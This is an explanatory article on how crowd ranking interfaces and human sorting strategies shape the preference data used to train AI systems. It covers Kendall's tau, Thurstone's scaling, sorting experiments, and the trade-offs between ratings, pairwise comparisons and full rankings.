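# Learning how people rank things: crowd ranking interfaces and the preference data they give AI systems

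## What is a ranking task, and what can it measure?

In a ranking task, people put a set of items in order, such as cities by population, crimes by seriousness, or summaries of a news article by quality. Psychologists have used such tasks for about a century to measure opinions and attitudes, and AI developers now use them to train systems to behave as people want. Ranking tasks are one form of *elicitation*, which means using a designed task to get people to state their judgments or preferences.

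Suppose a worker on an online crowdsourcing site sees a news article and five short summaries of it, labelled A to E and listed in random order. She is told to put the best one at the top. She reads the summaries, drags them up and down until she is satisfied with the order, and submits B, A, C, E, D. She earns a few cents, and the next article loads.

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) ran a study much like this, reported in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They recruited people through Prolific, a site that supplies research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. In the final sample, 180 people judged machine-written summaries of news articles, some by dragging boxes into order and others with sliders or buttons.

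### The parts of the loop

The summaries are the *items*. In the study by Ou and colleagues, a language model wrote them on demand, and four settings controlled things like their length and how random the wording was, so the supply of possible summaries was practically endless. A *selection rule* picked the few that a person would see. For the first four rounds, it spread its choices across the range of settings and ignored the person's answers. From the fifth round on, an optimiser used the earlier answers to choose the next settings. People could stop once they were satisfied, and the program stopped them after twenty rounds.

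The *interface* includes the wording of the question as well as the layout. It determines which answers are possible, such as whether two summaries can tie or whether someone can answer "I don't know". The *person* brings knowledge, taste and perhaps a wish to finish quickly. In *Human-powered Sorts and Joins*, Marcus, Wu and colleagues (2011) built a system that sends small jobs to online workers. They found it worthwhile to ask several people each question (five by default), because workers make mistakes and some click through without thinking to get paid sooner.

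When several people answer the same question, *aggregation* combines their judgments into one ranking. The simplest method is a majority vote. Ou and colleagues did not aggregate answers, because each person's answers steered only that person's own summaries. *A General Early-Stopping Module for Crowdsourced Ranking* (2019) describes the crowd version of the loop, in which one component infers a ranking from all the answers so far and another assigns the next batch of questions. The loop runs until the budget is gone or further answers would hardly change the order.

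Changing any of these parts can change the final ranking, even if nobody has changed their mind. For example, if five workers all find summaries A and B equally good but the page doesn't allow ties, each worker has to guess. Because five is an odd number, one summary will win the majority vote.

### Ways of answering

The page with five draggable boxes is a *listwise task*, which shows three or more items at once for the worker to order or rate. The worker's answer is a *full ranking*, an order over all the items. If the page had asked only for her best two, in order, she would have given a *partial ranking*. If it showed the same summaries one at a time above a scale of 1 to 5 stars, each answer would be a *rating*, a judgment of one item on a scale. If it showed them two at a time and asked which was better, each choice would be a *pairwise comparison*.

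Designers often mix these. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), an evaluation of AI-generated images, raters first choose between pairs. They then see a ranking of the images, with the names of the AI models hidden, and write down what influenced their decision. After that, they score each image for usability, visual appeal and how well it follows the prompt.

One reason for the mixing is that a ranking leaves out things a rating can capture. Nobarany, Oram and colleagues noticed this in *The Design Space of Opinion Measurement Interfaces* (2012) when they asked people to sort films into a list. The list showed that someone liked one film more than another, but not whether the person liked either, so the researchers had to divide it into zones for like, neutral and dislike. A ranking also leaves out how much more someone likes one item than another. The worker who submitted B, A, C,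 E, D may think B is superb and the other four dreadful, or may see hardly any difference between the five.

The worker may also have had no order in mind for some of the summaries. A *tie*, or indifference, is a judgment that two items are equally good. An *incomplete preference* is the absence of a settled preference between them. The person hesitates in both cases, but a slight improvement to one item should break a tie, while it will not settle an incomplete preference. For example, if one summary is accurate but dull and the other is lively but slightly imprecise, fixing a comma will not help a worker who cannot compare them. One of the 16 participants in the final film experiment by Nobarany and colleagues described a pair of this kind: "One is funny, one has a great story." In the ranking interfaces that allowed ties, Ou and colleagues provided an "I don't know" option separate from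 equal placement. Many other interfaces accept neither answer, so they record a strict preference even when the person has none.

### Ten comparisons inside one ranking

A full ranking of five items contains ten pairwise comparisons. The worker ranked the items B, A, C, E, D, so B is above four items, A above three, C above two and E above one, which makes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 comparisons. In general, *n* items form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so twenty items form 190.

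In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931), the psychologist Louis Thurstone saved labour by deriving paired comparisons from rankings. Sorting twenty specimens is quicker than answering a separate question about each of the 190 possible pairs. He used data from a colleague, Hevner, who had asked 370 people to sort twenty handwriting samples by excellence. Hevner had also collected paired comparisons directly, and the two methods gave practically identical scales.

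That is good evidence for handwriting, but the comparisons implied by a ranking are still a different kind of data from comparisons that people make one by one. Comparing five items in pairs takes ten questions with two possible answers each, which allows 1,024 patterns of answers. Only 120 of those match a ranking. All the others contain a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. When people answer pair by pair, a researcher can see any circles and ask what went wrong. Dragging boxes into a single column makes circles impossible, so the comparisons implied by a ranking are always consistent, even when the person's opinions are inconsistent.

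Counting pairs also gives the usual measure of how far two rankings agree. Suppose a second worker submits A, B, C, D, E. The two workers disagree about A and B, and about D and E. They agree on the other eight pairs. *Kendall's tau* is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the number of all pairs:

τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* gives an equivalent formula: τ = 2*S* / (*n*(*n* − 1)), where *S* is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs. In this example, τ is 12/20. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The formula assumes there are no ties, but statisticians have adjusted versions for data that contain them.

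A tau value means little unless the reader knows how long the list was. With five items, 14 of the 120 possible orders have a tau of 0.6 or higher with the first worker's ranking, so someone who orders the items at random has about a 12% chance of scoring that high. With ten items, the chance falls to about 1%.

Tau also gives every pair equal weight. In the example, the two workers disagree about which summary is best (A or B) and which is worst (D or E), and each disagreement changes tau by the same amount. But for someone who only wants to publish the best summary, only the disagreement over A and B matters.

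Papers use the name "Kendall tau distance" for different measures, so the same two rankings can get different values. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), it is the number of disagreeing pairs, which would be 2 here. Other papers divide that number by the total number of pairs and get 0.2. In *Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification* (2019), it is the share of pairs that agree, which is 0.8 here, so a "distance" of 1 means perfect agreement.

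### With and without an answer key

Some ranking tasks have a true order. Lee, Steyvers and Miller (2014), in *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings*, asked 26 undergraduates to lay out 44 cards, one for each US president, in order of office. In other tasks, students dragged ten items on a screen into order: cities by population, rivers by length, films by release date, materials by hardness. *Elicitation and aggregation of multimodal estimates improve wisdom of crowd effects* cites further tasks of this type, such as sorting images by the number of dots in them. Success is easy to check in these tasks because the true order is known. Lee and colleagues counted the pairs of items each student put in the wrong order, and compared that count with what random orders would produce. Students did far better than chance at ordering countries by land area, and much less well at ordering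 European cities by population.

The answer key need not exist yet when people answer. Lee and colleagues also had students predict how the teams in American football and basketball leagues would finish, and scored the predictions once the final standings were known. Most students did little better than chance, but without the standings their lists would have looked like reasonable opinions.

Ranking tasks about taste or value have no answer key, and no later outcome will supply one. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone asked 266 students at the University of Chicago which of two offences was more serious, for all 171 pairs of nineteen offences. He stated that he was measuring seriousness "as judged", and he accepted that the students might be quite wrong by some objective standard of harm, which he was not trying to measure.

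Thurstone could check whether the scale was internally consistent. He used the students' answers to place each offence on a scale, then used those positions to calculate what share of students should judge one offence worse than another. For seduction against forgery, the calculated share was 83% and the actual share was 82%. Other pairs were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, occasionally 8 or 9. The fit is respectable, but the test is limited because the scale was derived from the same answers it was tested against. The scale also hid at least one reversal. It placed rape above homicide, but 56% of the students called homicide worse when they compared the two directly. Thurstone thought this might be noise. Even a consistent scale can reflect a shared prejudice rather than a considered view.

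Another check is to ask people which ranking best fits their preferences. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), 600 crowd workers judged ten images by three methods, one of which took 45 pairwise comparisons. Software built a ranking from each worker's answers under each method, and the worker chose the best fit of the three without being told which method had produced which ranking. This comes closer to measuring the person's preferences than checking internal consistency does, because the person can reject the result. But it still relies on another judgment, made through another interface, by someone who has just spent several minutes thinking about the same ten images.

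Researchers also measure success by agreement with other people, which changes what "success" means. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) presents a payment rule that rewards a worker for every pair placed in the same order as a peer placed it, and proves that the rule is truthful, which means roughly that workers do best by reporting honestly when the others are honest. Such a rule makes sense for discouraging careless clicking when there is no answer key, but agreement would be an odd measure of correctness, since two people with different tastes can disagree and both be reporting accurately. Yet tests of aggregation methods commonly use something close to it. Of the four real data sets in *Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation*, one takes an expert's order as the "ground truth", one takes the order on which most workers agreed, one takes the grades of six teaching assistants,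 and one takes the output of a standard statistical model fitted to all the answers. A method that scores well on these has matched an authority or a majority, which may be nearly as good as matching the truth on a question of fact, but on a question of taste is only matching another opinion.

Many practical tasks fall between those that have a true order and those that don't. Summaries have a true order when sorted by length, but not when sorted by how pleasant they are to read. Ou and colleagues asked people to make the article as short as possible while preserving its meaning, which involves both measurement and judgment. They counted words and measured the overlap between each machine summary and a human-written one, but cautioned that such scores are not true measurements of quality.

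### A short history

Thurstone's work of the 1920s grew out of psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations. A psychophysicist would hand people two objects of known weight and count how often they picked out the heavier. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone proposed using such counts to estimate values that nobody knew, for things like handwriting, children's drawings and opinions on disputed public issues. The more people agree on which of two items ranks higher, the farther apart the method places them. His equation turned the share of people choosing each item into what are now called latent scores, which can't be observed directly and represent how strong or good people find each item. The study of offences applied this method to about 45,000 answers underlined on paper. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called his unit of measurement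 "frankly subjective" but still valued the method for its formal checks of consistency.

Online crowd work, which spread from the late 2000s, made answers of this sort cheap. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, employers typically paid 1 to 5 cents a task when Marcus and colleagues wrote about it in 2011. Sorting was one of the operations their system sent to workers. In 2017, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* gave the comparisons a new use. People watched pairs of short segments of an AI system's behaviour and said which they preferred, and the system learned from those choices what to aim for. Wilson and colleagues had used similar queries earlier. The procedure is again a loop, which *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) breaks into four phases: collect behaviour, ask for preferences, infer a reward model that scores behaviour,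 and train the system to score well. In that version, people can also answer "equal". Researchers are still developing the method for simulated robots, as in *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026), and a closely related method trains chatbots. The 2017 experiments also ran into the old problem with answer keys. The researchers could measure how much reward the trained system earned when a task came with a known reward, but they had to judge the behaviour themselves when the goal existed only in the preferences of the person answering.

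## How do people go about putting items in order?

A final ranking shows the order of the items but not how the worker arrived at it. The worker who submitted B, A, C, E, D may have picked the best summary, then the best of the remaining four, and so on. She may have split the five into good and bad ones and then ordered each group. Or she may have read only three of them carefully and left E and D where the page had put them.

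A log of every move can often distinguish these cases. It can also show that someone used a sound method but got the wrong answer, since a person who follows a good procedure but makes one mistake may end with the same order as someone who clicked at random. But the log leaves out most of the comparisons, because people make them in their heads and the computer records only the moves that follow.

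Some psychologists get around this by hiding the values. The screen shows a row of items, such as rabbits standing behind a wall, and the person has to arrange them by height without seeing how tall they are. She can pick only two at a time, and they swap places only if they are in the wrong order. She has to click to make each comparison, so the log contains all the information she had about their heights.

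### Selection sort and shaker sort

Suppose there are four rabbits with heights 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the shortest should end up on the left.

In *selection sort*, the person settles one position at a time. She compares the rabbit in position 1 with each of the others in turn and swaps them whenever the other is shorter, so after three comparisons the shortest rabbit is in position 1. She then does the same for position 2, and so on.

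In *shaker sort*, she compares only neighbouring rabbits. She sweeps from left to right, which moves the tallest rabbit to the right-hand end, then sweeps back, which moves the shortest to the left-hand end. She goes back and forth until the row is in order.

| Comparison | Selection sort: positions | Row afterwards | Shaker sort: positions | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 1 4 2 | | 3 1 4 2 |
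| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 3 4 2 (swap) | 1 and 2 | 1 3 4 2 (swap) |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 3 4 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 3 4 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 3 4 2 | 3 and 4 | 1 3 2 4 (swap) |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 3 4 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 2 3 4 (swap) |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | 1 2 4 3 (swap) | 1 and 2 | 1 2 3 4 |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | 1 2 3 4 (swap) | | |

The two methods produce different sequences of comparisons. In selection sort, one of the two compared positions stays fixed while the other moves along the row. The sequence of positions is the same whatever the starting order, so six items always take 15 comparisons. Shaker sort compares neighbouring pairs along the row and then back again, and the number of comparisons depends on how jumbled the row was at the start.

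Programmers write selection sort a little differently, scanning the whole list for the smallest item and then making one swap. In the worked example in *Empirical Evaluation of Unoptimized Sorting Algorithms on 8-Bit AVR Arduino Microcontrollers*, the first pass turns 5, 2, 4, 1, 3 into 1, 2, 4, 5, 3. Under the rabbit rules, the same pass would give 1, 5, 4, 2, 3, because the person swaps each out-of-order pair as they compare it. This keeps the shortest rabbit found so far in position 1, so the person doesn't have to remember which one it was.

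### Which methods people find, and which they pass on

Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, gave a task of this kind to 3,450 people online. Each person had to find the hidden order of six images, and earned more for using fewer comparisons. The first 150 people worked alone and counted as the first generation. The researchers divided everyone else into 20 populations, each with 11 more generations of 15 people. These people could learn from up to three members of the generation before, who had left a description and a demonstration of their method. Only people in ten of the populations could see how well these potential teachers had scored before choosing among them.

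Of the 150 people who worked alone, only 66 used a method that the researchers could identify. Selection sort was the most common, with 26 users, followed by *gnome sort*, with 20. In gnome sort, a person goes along the row from left to right, comparing neighbours. When two are out of order, she swaps them and keeps moving the smaller one left until it is in place, then returns to where she broke off. If the six items start in order, five comparisons are enough. But she has to remember where she broke off, and her next step depends on the result of the last one.

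Selection sort spread early in both kinds of population. In the ten populations where people could not see their teachers' scores, it kept spreading and dominated nine by the last four generations. In the ten where people could see the scores, selection sort began to decline after the third generation, and gnome sort came to dominate eight. By the last two generations, more than half the people in those populations were using gnome sort.

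Thompson and colleagues attribute this to how easily each method passes from one person to the next. Selection sort has a fixed sequence, so it is easy to describe and copy. Gnome sort is hard to copy even from an expert. About 65% of those who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers. Visible scores made up for these losses by sending more learners to people who used gnome sort. But ease of description can't be the full explanation, because bubble sort, in which a person repeatedly sweeps along the neighbours in the same direction, also has a fixed sequence and stayed rare.

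Practice alone had a smaller effect. In a follow-up experiment, people worked alone for 52 rounds, as many as four generations would have had in total. They did better than the populations without visible scores but worse than those with them.

Recent teaching also affects how people sort. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, had people with no programming background sort fruit by weight, using an on-screen balance scale. Those who learned to merge two ordered rows before learning to sort did better than those who learned to sort first. They also came up with divide-and-conquer methods, ordering small groups and then combining them, though this was far from spontaneous because they had just been taught to combine rows.

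Crowd workers usually rank items alone and without being taught a method, so the first generation in the study by Thompson and colleagues is probably the best guide to how they do it. More than half of that generation had no recognisable method, and on average they got about six and a half rounds out of ten right.

### Six rabbits behind a wall

*Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task* (Yang, Thompson and Kidd, 2025) reports an experiment in which children aged four to nine sorted rabbits on a touch screen. The analysis covers 123 children, all of whom could sort six rabbits in plain view. They then practised with the rabbits partly and fully hidden before six test rounds. Nobody told them which rabbits to compare. Each child announced when the row was finished, then learned whether it was right and how many comparisons it had taken.

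The children got the order right in 38.7% of test rounds, against 19.9% by chance. Yang and colleagues estimated this chance level by simulating random picks from each child's own starting row, with the same number of comparisons as the child had made. It is high for a task with 720 possible orders of six rabbits because rabbits swap only when they are in the wrong order. Every swap therefore improves the row, and even random tapping sometimes sorts it completely.

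To find out how the children sorted the rabbits, Yang and colleagues searched the logs for signature patterns of five comparisons in a row. Children often started on a method and drifted away from it, so a search for complete runs would have missed most of them. The signature of selection sort was comparing the rabbit at one end with each of the other five, and that of shaker sort was comparing neighbouring pairs in sequence, from left to right or right to left. A round counted as using a method if the method's signature appeared anywhere in it.

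By this rule, 230 of 667 rounds (34.5%) contained a recognisable algorithm. Of these, 110 matched selection sort and 141 matched shaker sort, with 21 counted in both groups. The share of rounds with a match rose from about 3% at age four to 54% at age nine. The odds of a correct final order were about five times higher in rounds with a match.

The rule is loose enough that a child who finds the shortest rabbit and then flounders still counts as using selection sort, after only a third of the algorithm's 15 comparisons. Bubble sort also begins with a single sweep along the row, and gnome sort needs only that sweep if the rabbits start in order. In the four-rabbit example above, gnome sort would leave the same record as shaker sort. Yang and colleagues left gnome sort out of the search because it is hard to detect in such short logs.

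They calculated that chance would produce the selection sort signature in only 0.003% of rounds and the shaker sort signature in 0.13%. This rules out luck, but habit could still explain the shaker sort rounds. A child who taps along the row from left to right, simply because it is a row, would produce that signature with no idea of sorting. It is harder to see what habit would make a child test one rabbit against all the others, so the 110 selection sort rounds are better evidence of a method. The search will also have missed some methods. Some of the unmatched rounds ended in the correct order, and the children in them may have used a procedure that nobody was looking for.

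### Sorting things in plain view

In *Minimizing Time-to-Rank*, Li, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) logged every drag as crowd workers put lists of numbers in ascending order. Sorting five numbers took an average of 7.75 seconds and about three drags. Sorting ten took 24.4 seconds and nearly eight drags, so doubling the list roughly tripled the time.

The researchers checked each drag against selection sort and *insertion sort*, in which a person takes the next item and puts it in its place among those already in order. With five numbers, 76% of drags produced exactly the list that one step of either method would have produced, and with ten numbers 66% did. One drag can turn a five-item list into 16 other orders, of which at most two would count as a match, so people were clearly not dragging at random. But people can see the order of numbers at a glance, whereas with summaries they might read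 for several minutes before making the same few drags.

In *The scaling of mental computation in a sorting task* (Haridi, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 73 adults sorted rectangles by height in their heads, without dragging them. Each round showed one to seven coloured rectangles of different heights, and people pressed the space bar when they had finished sorting. The rectangles then disappeared, a coloured circle appeared, and the person had to say where the rectangle of that colour stood in the sorted row. Because more rectangles also take longer to memorise, people did matching rounds in which the rectangles were already in order. Haridi and colleagues subtracted those times and treated the remainder as sorting time.

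Sorting time grew by roughly the same amount with each extra rectangle. Selection sort makes as many comparisons as there are pairs, which is 3 for three rectangles and 15 for six, so someone who ran it mentally at a steady pace would take five times as long to sort six as to sort three. The data favoured linear growth over growth with the square of the number of rectangles by a factor of more than 100.

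Computer scientists have proved that any exact sorting method that relies only on comparing pairs needs, on average, a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as *n* log *n*, which is faster than straight-line growth. If people's sorting time really grows more slowly than *n* log *n*, they must be using something besides pairwise comparisons. One candidate is *bucket sort*. A person who knows the range of possible heights can put a tall rectangle near the right-hand end without comparing it with the others. The heights in this experiment rose in equal steps, which would have made that easier. Haridi and colleagues used bucket sort in their computer model, but only as a stand-in for any method with straight-line growth.

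However, *n* log *n* is almost straight over a range of one to seven items. With logarithms to base 2, the fourth to seventh rectangles add 3.2, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.1, and so slight a bend is easily lost in noisy response times. The direct comparison slightly favoured *n* log *n*, but the data were only 1.92 times as likely under it as under a straight line, which is too little to decide between them. Although a second test, on the increase from each length to the next, favoured the straight line, an efficient pairwise method such as *merge sort* remains possible.

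The curve may also look flatter than it should. Haridi and colleagues dropped responses that took longer than ten seconds, in case people had left the screen, and this probably removed more long rows than short ones. People also made more mistakes on longer rows, so some may have sorted only part of the row and hoped for an easy question. People adapted to the questions, becoming faster in rounds that only asked about the tallest rectangle, although nobody had told them about the pattern.

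### Scoring first and ranking afterwards

Bucket sort amounts to judging each item against a scale and then ordering the items by their positions on it. Kemp and Grace (2014), in *How do people order stimuli?*, found more direct evidence that people do this. They asked 24 people to rank lines on cards by length, without rearranging the cards. When all the cards lay face up, people ranked the lines directly in 18 of 24 cases. When they could turn over only one card at a time, and each card only once, nobody ranked them directly. Nearly everyone wrote down a measure of each line, such as an estimate in centimetres, and put the measures in order afterwards.

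This is because a bare order is awkward to remember. Someone who remembers three summaries only as "B, then A, then C" has to recall what they were like to place a fourth, whereas with scores of 9, 7 and 4 out of 10, they only have to score the new one. In another experiment, with 25 cards visible one at a time, people took an average of 984 seconds to rank the lines on the cards and 192 seconds to estimate their lengths as percentages. With ten cards in full view, the gap was small, at 81 seconds for ranking and 66 for estimating.

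Sorting into rough groups first can also save work. Kemp and Grace give the example of sorting a pack of cards by suit and value. Looking for the ace of spades, then the king of spades, and so on takes about 689 judgments on average. Dealing the cards into suits and then ordering each suit takes about 234.

The same researchers also tried photographs, where judgment depends more on taste. They asked 26 people to rank 20 photographs by artistic quality after seeing each one once. Twelve people sorted them into groups first, four scored them, eight ranked them directly, and the other two cases were unclear. These counts rely on people's notes and their own accounts of what they did, which may be unreliable. A simpler experiment avoided that problem by having 40 other people assess the same photographs using any measure they liked. Only two chose to rank them, while 27 gave marks out of ten.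 Both of those who ranked were among the 20 people who could see all the photographs at once. With lines, by contrast, 16 of the 20 people who saw ten at once chose to rank them.

*Criteria Sliders* (Tompkin, Kim and colleagues, 2017) used the longest list in these studies, with seven people asked to arrange 201 paintings from abstract to concrete. No screen could show all the paintings at a useful size, so the researchers printed them and had people tape them to a large wall. Most people used some mixture of bubble, insertion and merge sort, though the paper gives no counts. The task took 158 minutes on average. Sorting in an on-screen drag-and-drop list was even slower, despite buttons for jumping to different parts of the list.

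Those times were too short for anyone to have compared every painting with every other. With 20,100 pairs, each comparison would have had to take less than half a second. Merge sort needs at most 1,353 comparisons for a list of that length, which would have allowed about seven seconds for each.

The seven rankings agreed only moderately. The average Kendall's tau between two people was 0.62, which means they put about 81% of pairs in the same order. Some of the disagreement must come from different ideas of what "abstract" means, and some may come from fatigue, since people had been taping up paintings for two hours. One ranking from each person is not enough to separate the two.

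### When the machine picks the comparisons

In many interfaces, a program chooses which items the person compares. It shows two items, records the answer and decides what to show next, sometimes by running a sorting algorithm. The log then shows the program's method of ordering the items instead of the person's, but it can include response times, which may hint at how strong a preference is.

The program also does the bookkeeping, including remembering where the sort broke off, which people found hard in gnome sort. But the method with the fewest comparisons may not take the least effort. As a round went on, the children in the study by Yang and colleagues became more likely to reuse a position from the comparison they had just made. This put a burden on memory with hidden rabbits, but with long texts it would probably save work, because the person would already have read one of the two.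 A program that picks pairs at random loses that saving.

Imposing a sorting method may do little harm when there is a right answer. Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive decision-making strategies in a haptic angle sorting task*, had 18 blindfolded people sort five raised angles by touch. In one session, they had to find the smallest angle, then the next smallest, and so on. In another, they could choose their own method, and most began by finding the smallest and largest angles. They made more adjustments in the free session, 3.89 on average against 1.72, although the paper's abstract describes the free method as more efficient. Accuracy did not differ detectably, but a study of 18 people could easily miss a modest difference. In matters of taste, the extra rearranging might be worth more if it helps people find out what they think, but a program that moves on after every answer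 doesn't allow it.

A program can also propose an order for the person to correct. Li and colleagues found that starting from a list built from earlier rounds, instead of a random one, cut sorting time by up to half. A suggested order is harmless when people are sorting numbers, but they point out that when people are ranking preferences, someone undecided between two options may come to prefer whichever one the list puts first.

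Even when asked to compare pairs, people may give each item a private grade and compare the grades. In the free-choice experiment with twenty photographs, people who did not rank them used about seven different grades on average. Even if someone spread the photographs as evenly as possible over seven grades, 19 of the 190 pairs would be tied, and a person required to pick a winner in those pairs would be guessing.

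Most of this evidence concerns things like height, length and number, which have a true order. In the hidden-value experiments, people only chose which two items to compare, and the computer always gave the correct answer. Preferences may not fit together so neatly. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and uses selection sort to put the best first. If the list starts as A, B, C, she ends with C, A, B. If it starts as B, C, A, she ends with A, B, C. The winner depends on the starting order, even though her preferences and method stay the same. This can't happen when rabbits are correctly compared by height, because heights have a true order. Sorting the paintings did require personal judgment, but people judged how abstract they were, not how good. The nearest thing to evidence about preferences is Kemp and Grace's work with photographs, but its 66 participants judged artistic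 quality, which is not quite the same as saying which photographs they liked.

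## Should people rate items, compare pairs or order a list?

The best format depends on what the ranking is for and how long each item takes to read. People finish a screen of two items much faster than a screen of four, but ordering a short list usually yields more information per minute. Only a score can show whether someone likes any of the items. Most experiments comparing the formats have measured speed, consistency or satisfaction. It is harder to test whether a format brings the final order closer to what people prefer, because matters of taste have no correct answers to check against.

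### The choices a designer makes

Ou and colleagues classify interfaces by how many items a person sees at once and the kind of answer they give. With one item, the answer has to be a score. With more, a person can score each item, put the items in order, or do both. If people order the items, the designer also has to decide whether to allow ties. Picking one favourite from a gallery also counts as an order, but it leaves the order of all the other items unknown.

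They built six interfaces to test:

- *Single slider*: one item, scored on a slider.
- *Pair*: two items, with buttons for the preferred one and ties allowed.
- *Slider list*: several items, each with its own slider.
- *Strict ranking*: boxes to drag into order, with no ties.
- *Ranking with ties*: the same boxes, but two can share a place.
- *Labelled ranking*: boxes to drag into slots labelled from "Terrible" to "Excellent", with ties allowed.

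All six also had an "I don't know" option. The last two look similar on screen but collect different data. If someone using an ordinary ranking puts one box in first place and another in fourth, the program moves the second box up to close the gap, because only the order counts. The labelled ranking keeps the gap, which shows that the person finds one item much better than the other.

Nobarany and colleagues also varied how much the screen reminded people of their earlier answers. Their first prototype was a normal star rating. The second showed, next to each number of stars, a film the person had already given that rating. The third placed each new film by comparing it with films already in the ranking, halving the remaining range each time, so that four comparisons could place a film among fifteen others. The fourth showed the whole ranked list. People used the reminders and preferred the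 interfaces that had them. One of those was a rating interface, so some of the appeal of ranking may come from seeing earlier items again, which a designer can offer without asking anyone to rank.

### When scores beat comparisons

Scoring is quick and familiar, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of items. But people have no fixed idea of what a score means. Nobarany and colleagues watched seven people rate things like films and restaurants. One, who seemed to have clear criteria for each number of stars, changed his rating of the first film after rating the second. Another gave a film 6 because it fell between two she had already rated 5 and 8, and was closer to the one rated 5. A third avoided the top score because "there can always be a better one". These people were comparing items, but anyone who saw only their scores could not tell which items they had in mind.

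People also differ in how generously they rate. If Ann gives summary A four stars and Ben gives summary B three, A may be better or Ann may be more generous. The problem largely goes away if each of them scores both summaries, because a generous person is generous to both. It doesn't arise if each of them picks the better summary instead of giving scores.

A comparison, however, records which item came out ahead but not the size of the gap. Suppose each score has a random error with standard deviation *s*. The difference between one person's scores for A and B then has an error of √2 × *s*, or about 1.41*s*. Let *c* be the error in the same person's sense of the difference when they compare A and B directly. If people compare by privately scoring each item, then *c* is also 1.41*s*, so the comparison is just as noisy as the scores and gives less information.

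For two items of nearly equal quality, and with errors that follow a bell curve, the cost of leaving out the size is known. A researcher needs π/2, or about 1.57, comparisons to match one pair of scores with the same error. Comparisons draw level only when

*c* < √(2/π) × √2 × *s* ≈ 1.13*s*

To be the better choice, a direct comparison has to be at least 20% less noisy than subtracting one score from the other. The threshold is lower if a comparison takes less time than two scores, or if different people score the two items. It is higher if the researcher wants to know the size of a large gap, because when everyone picks A over B, the comparisons show the order but not whether A is somewhat or vastly better.

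Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues studied this trade-off in *When Is It Better to Compare Than to Score?* (2014), using both theory and tasks on Mechanical Turk. They found that comparisons were usually faster and less noisy per answer but carried less information, so they gave better estimates only in tasks where their noise was low enough. A designer can therefore choose between them by running a small pilot that collects both kinds of answer. Some designers keep both. In the earlier study of *multimodal estimates*, for example, 300 people judged numbers of dots by ranking and by giving figures.

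### How much a longer list yields

A person can rank three proposals after reading each one once, but comparing them in three separate pairs means seeing each proposal twice. In *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies*, Lee, Goel and colleagues (2014) measured how much ranking saves. They worked with Finland's environment ministry on reforming the law on off-road traffic, such as snowmobiles. In the evaluation stage, 308 people rated, compared and ranked 240 ideas on 41 topics, and the website assigned these tasks partly at random.

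The time people needed rose almost linearly, by about 11 seconds for each extra proposal. The fitted line gives about 17 seconds for comparing two proposals, 28 for ranking three, 39 for four and 61 for six.

To compare these times fairly, Lee and colleagues divided each by the number of bits of information in the answer. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely answers. A list of *k* items has *k*! possible orders (*k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1), so a full ranking contains log₂ *k*! bits, which is 2.6 bits for three items, 4.6 for four and 9.5 for six. Compared with pairs, ranking three proposals took 33% less time per bit, ranking four took 48% less and ranking six took 63% less.

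Counting bits gives a more conservative estimate of the information in a ranking than counting pairs. A ranking of six items contains 15 pairwise comparisons, but many of them follow from the others. For example, if A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C.

The count still assumes that people chose every position deliberately. Someone who picks the best two proposals and leaves the other four where they were counts as providing the full 9.5 bits. Lee and colleagues did not test whether people ranked longer lists less accurately. The lists of different lengths also came from different topics. Under the usual rule, a ranking contained half the proposals in its topic, rounded up, so six-proposal rankings came from topics with eleven or twelve proposals. Only two such topics remain after the exceptions described in the paper. The 63% figure may therefore partly reflect those two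 topics, while the savings for three and four proposals come from more topics.

In an experiment described in *Ranking for Decision Making*, Kuhlman (2020) and her colleagues recruited 144 Mechanical Turk workers to build personal rankings of American colleges. Each worker dragged as many colleges as they liked into one of three layouts: a ranked list, pairs with the better college on the left, or three bins for high, medium and low. Software then learned from these examples to rank all the colleges in the data set.

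| | Bins | List | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| Colleges added, on average | 69.9 | 18.6 | 12.7 |
| Colleges removed again | 13.4 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Minutes spent | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Pairs for the software to learn from | 2,185 | 401 | 4.5 |

Workers using bins supplied nearly 500 times as many training pairs as those using the pair layout, in about the same time. But the pair layout took more effort than most pairwise tasks, because workers had to find both colleges and drag them into place. Usually, a program supplies the two items and the person clicks once. The comparison between bins and lists is fairer, although a few very long lists probably raised the average for lists, which has a confidence interval of 55 to 1,875 pairs.

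Counting pairs also overstates the advantage of the bins. After removals, workers left about 57 colleges in the bins and 13 in the list. Sorting 57 items into three bins gives at most 90 bits of information, while ordering 13 items gives about 33, so the advantage is less than threefold in bits, compared with more than fivefold in pairs. The bins also don't show the order within each bin, so they are a poor choice for finding the single best college.

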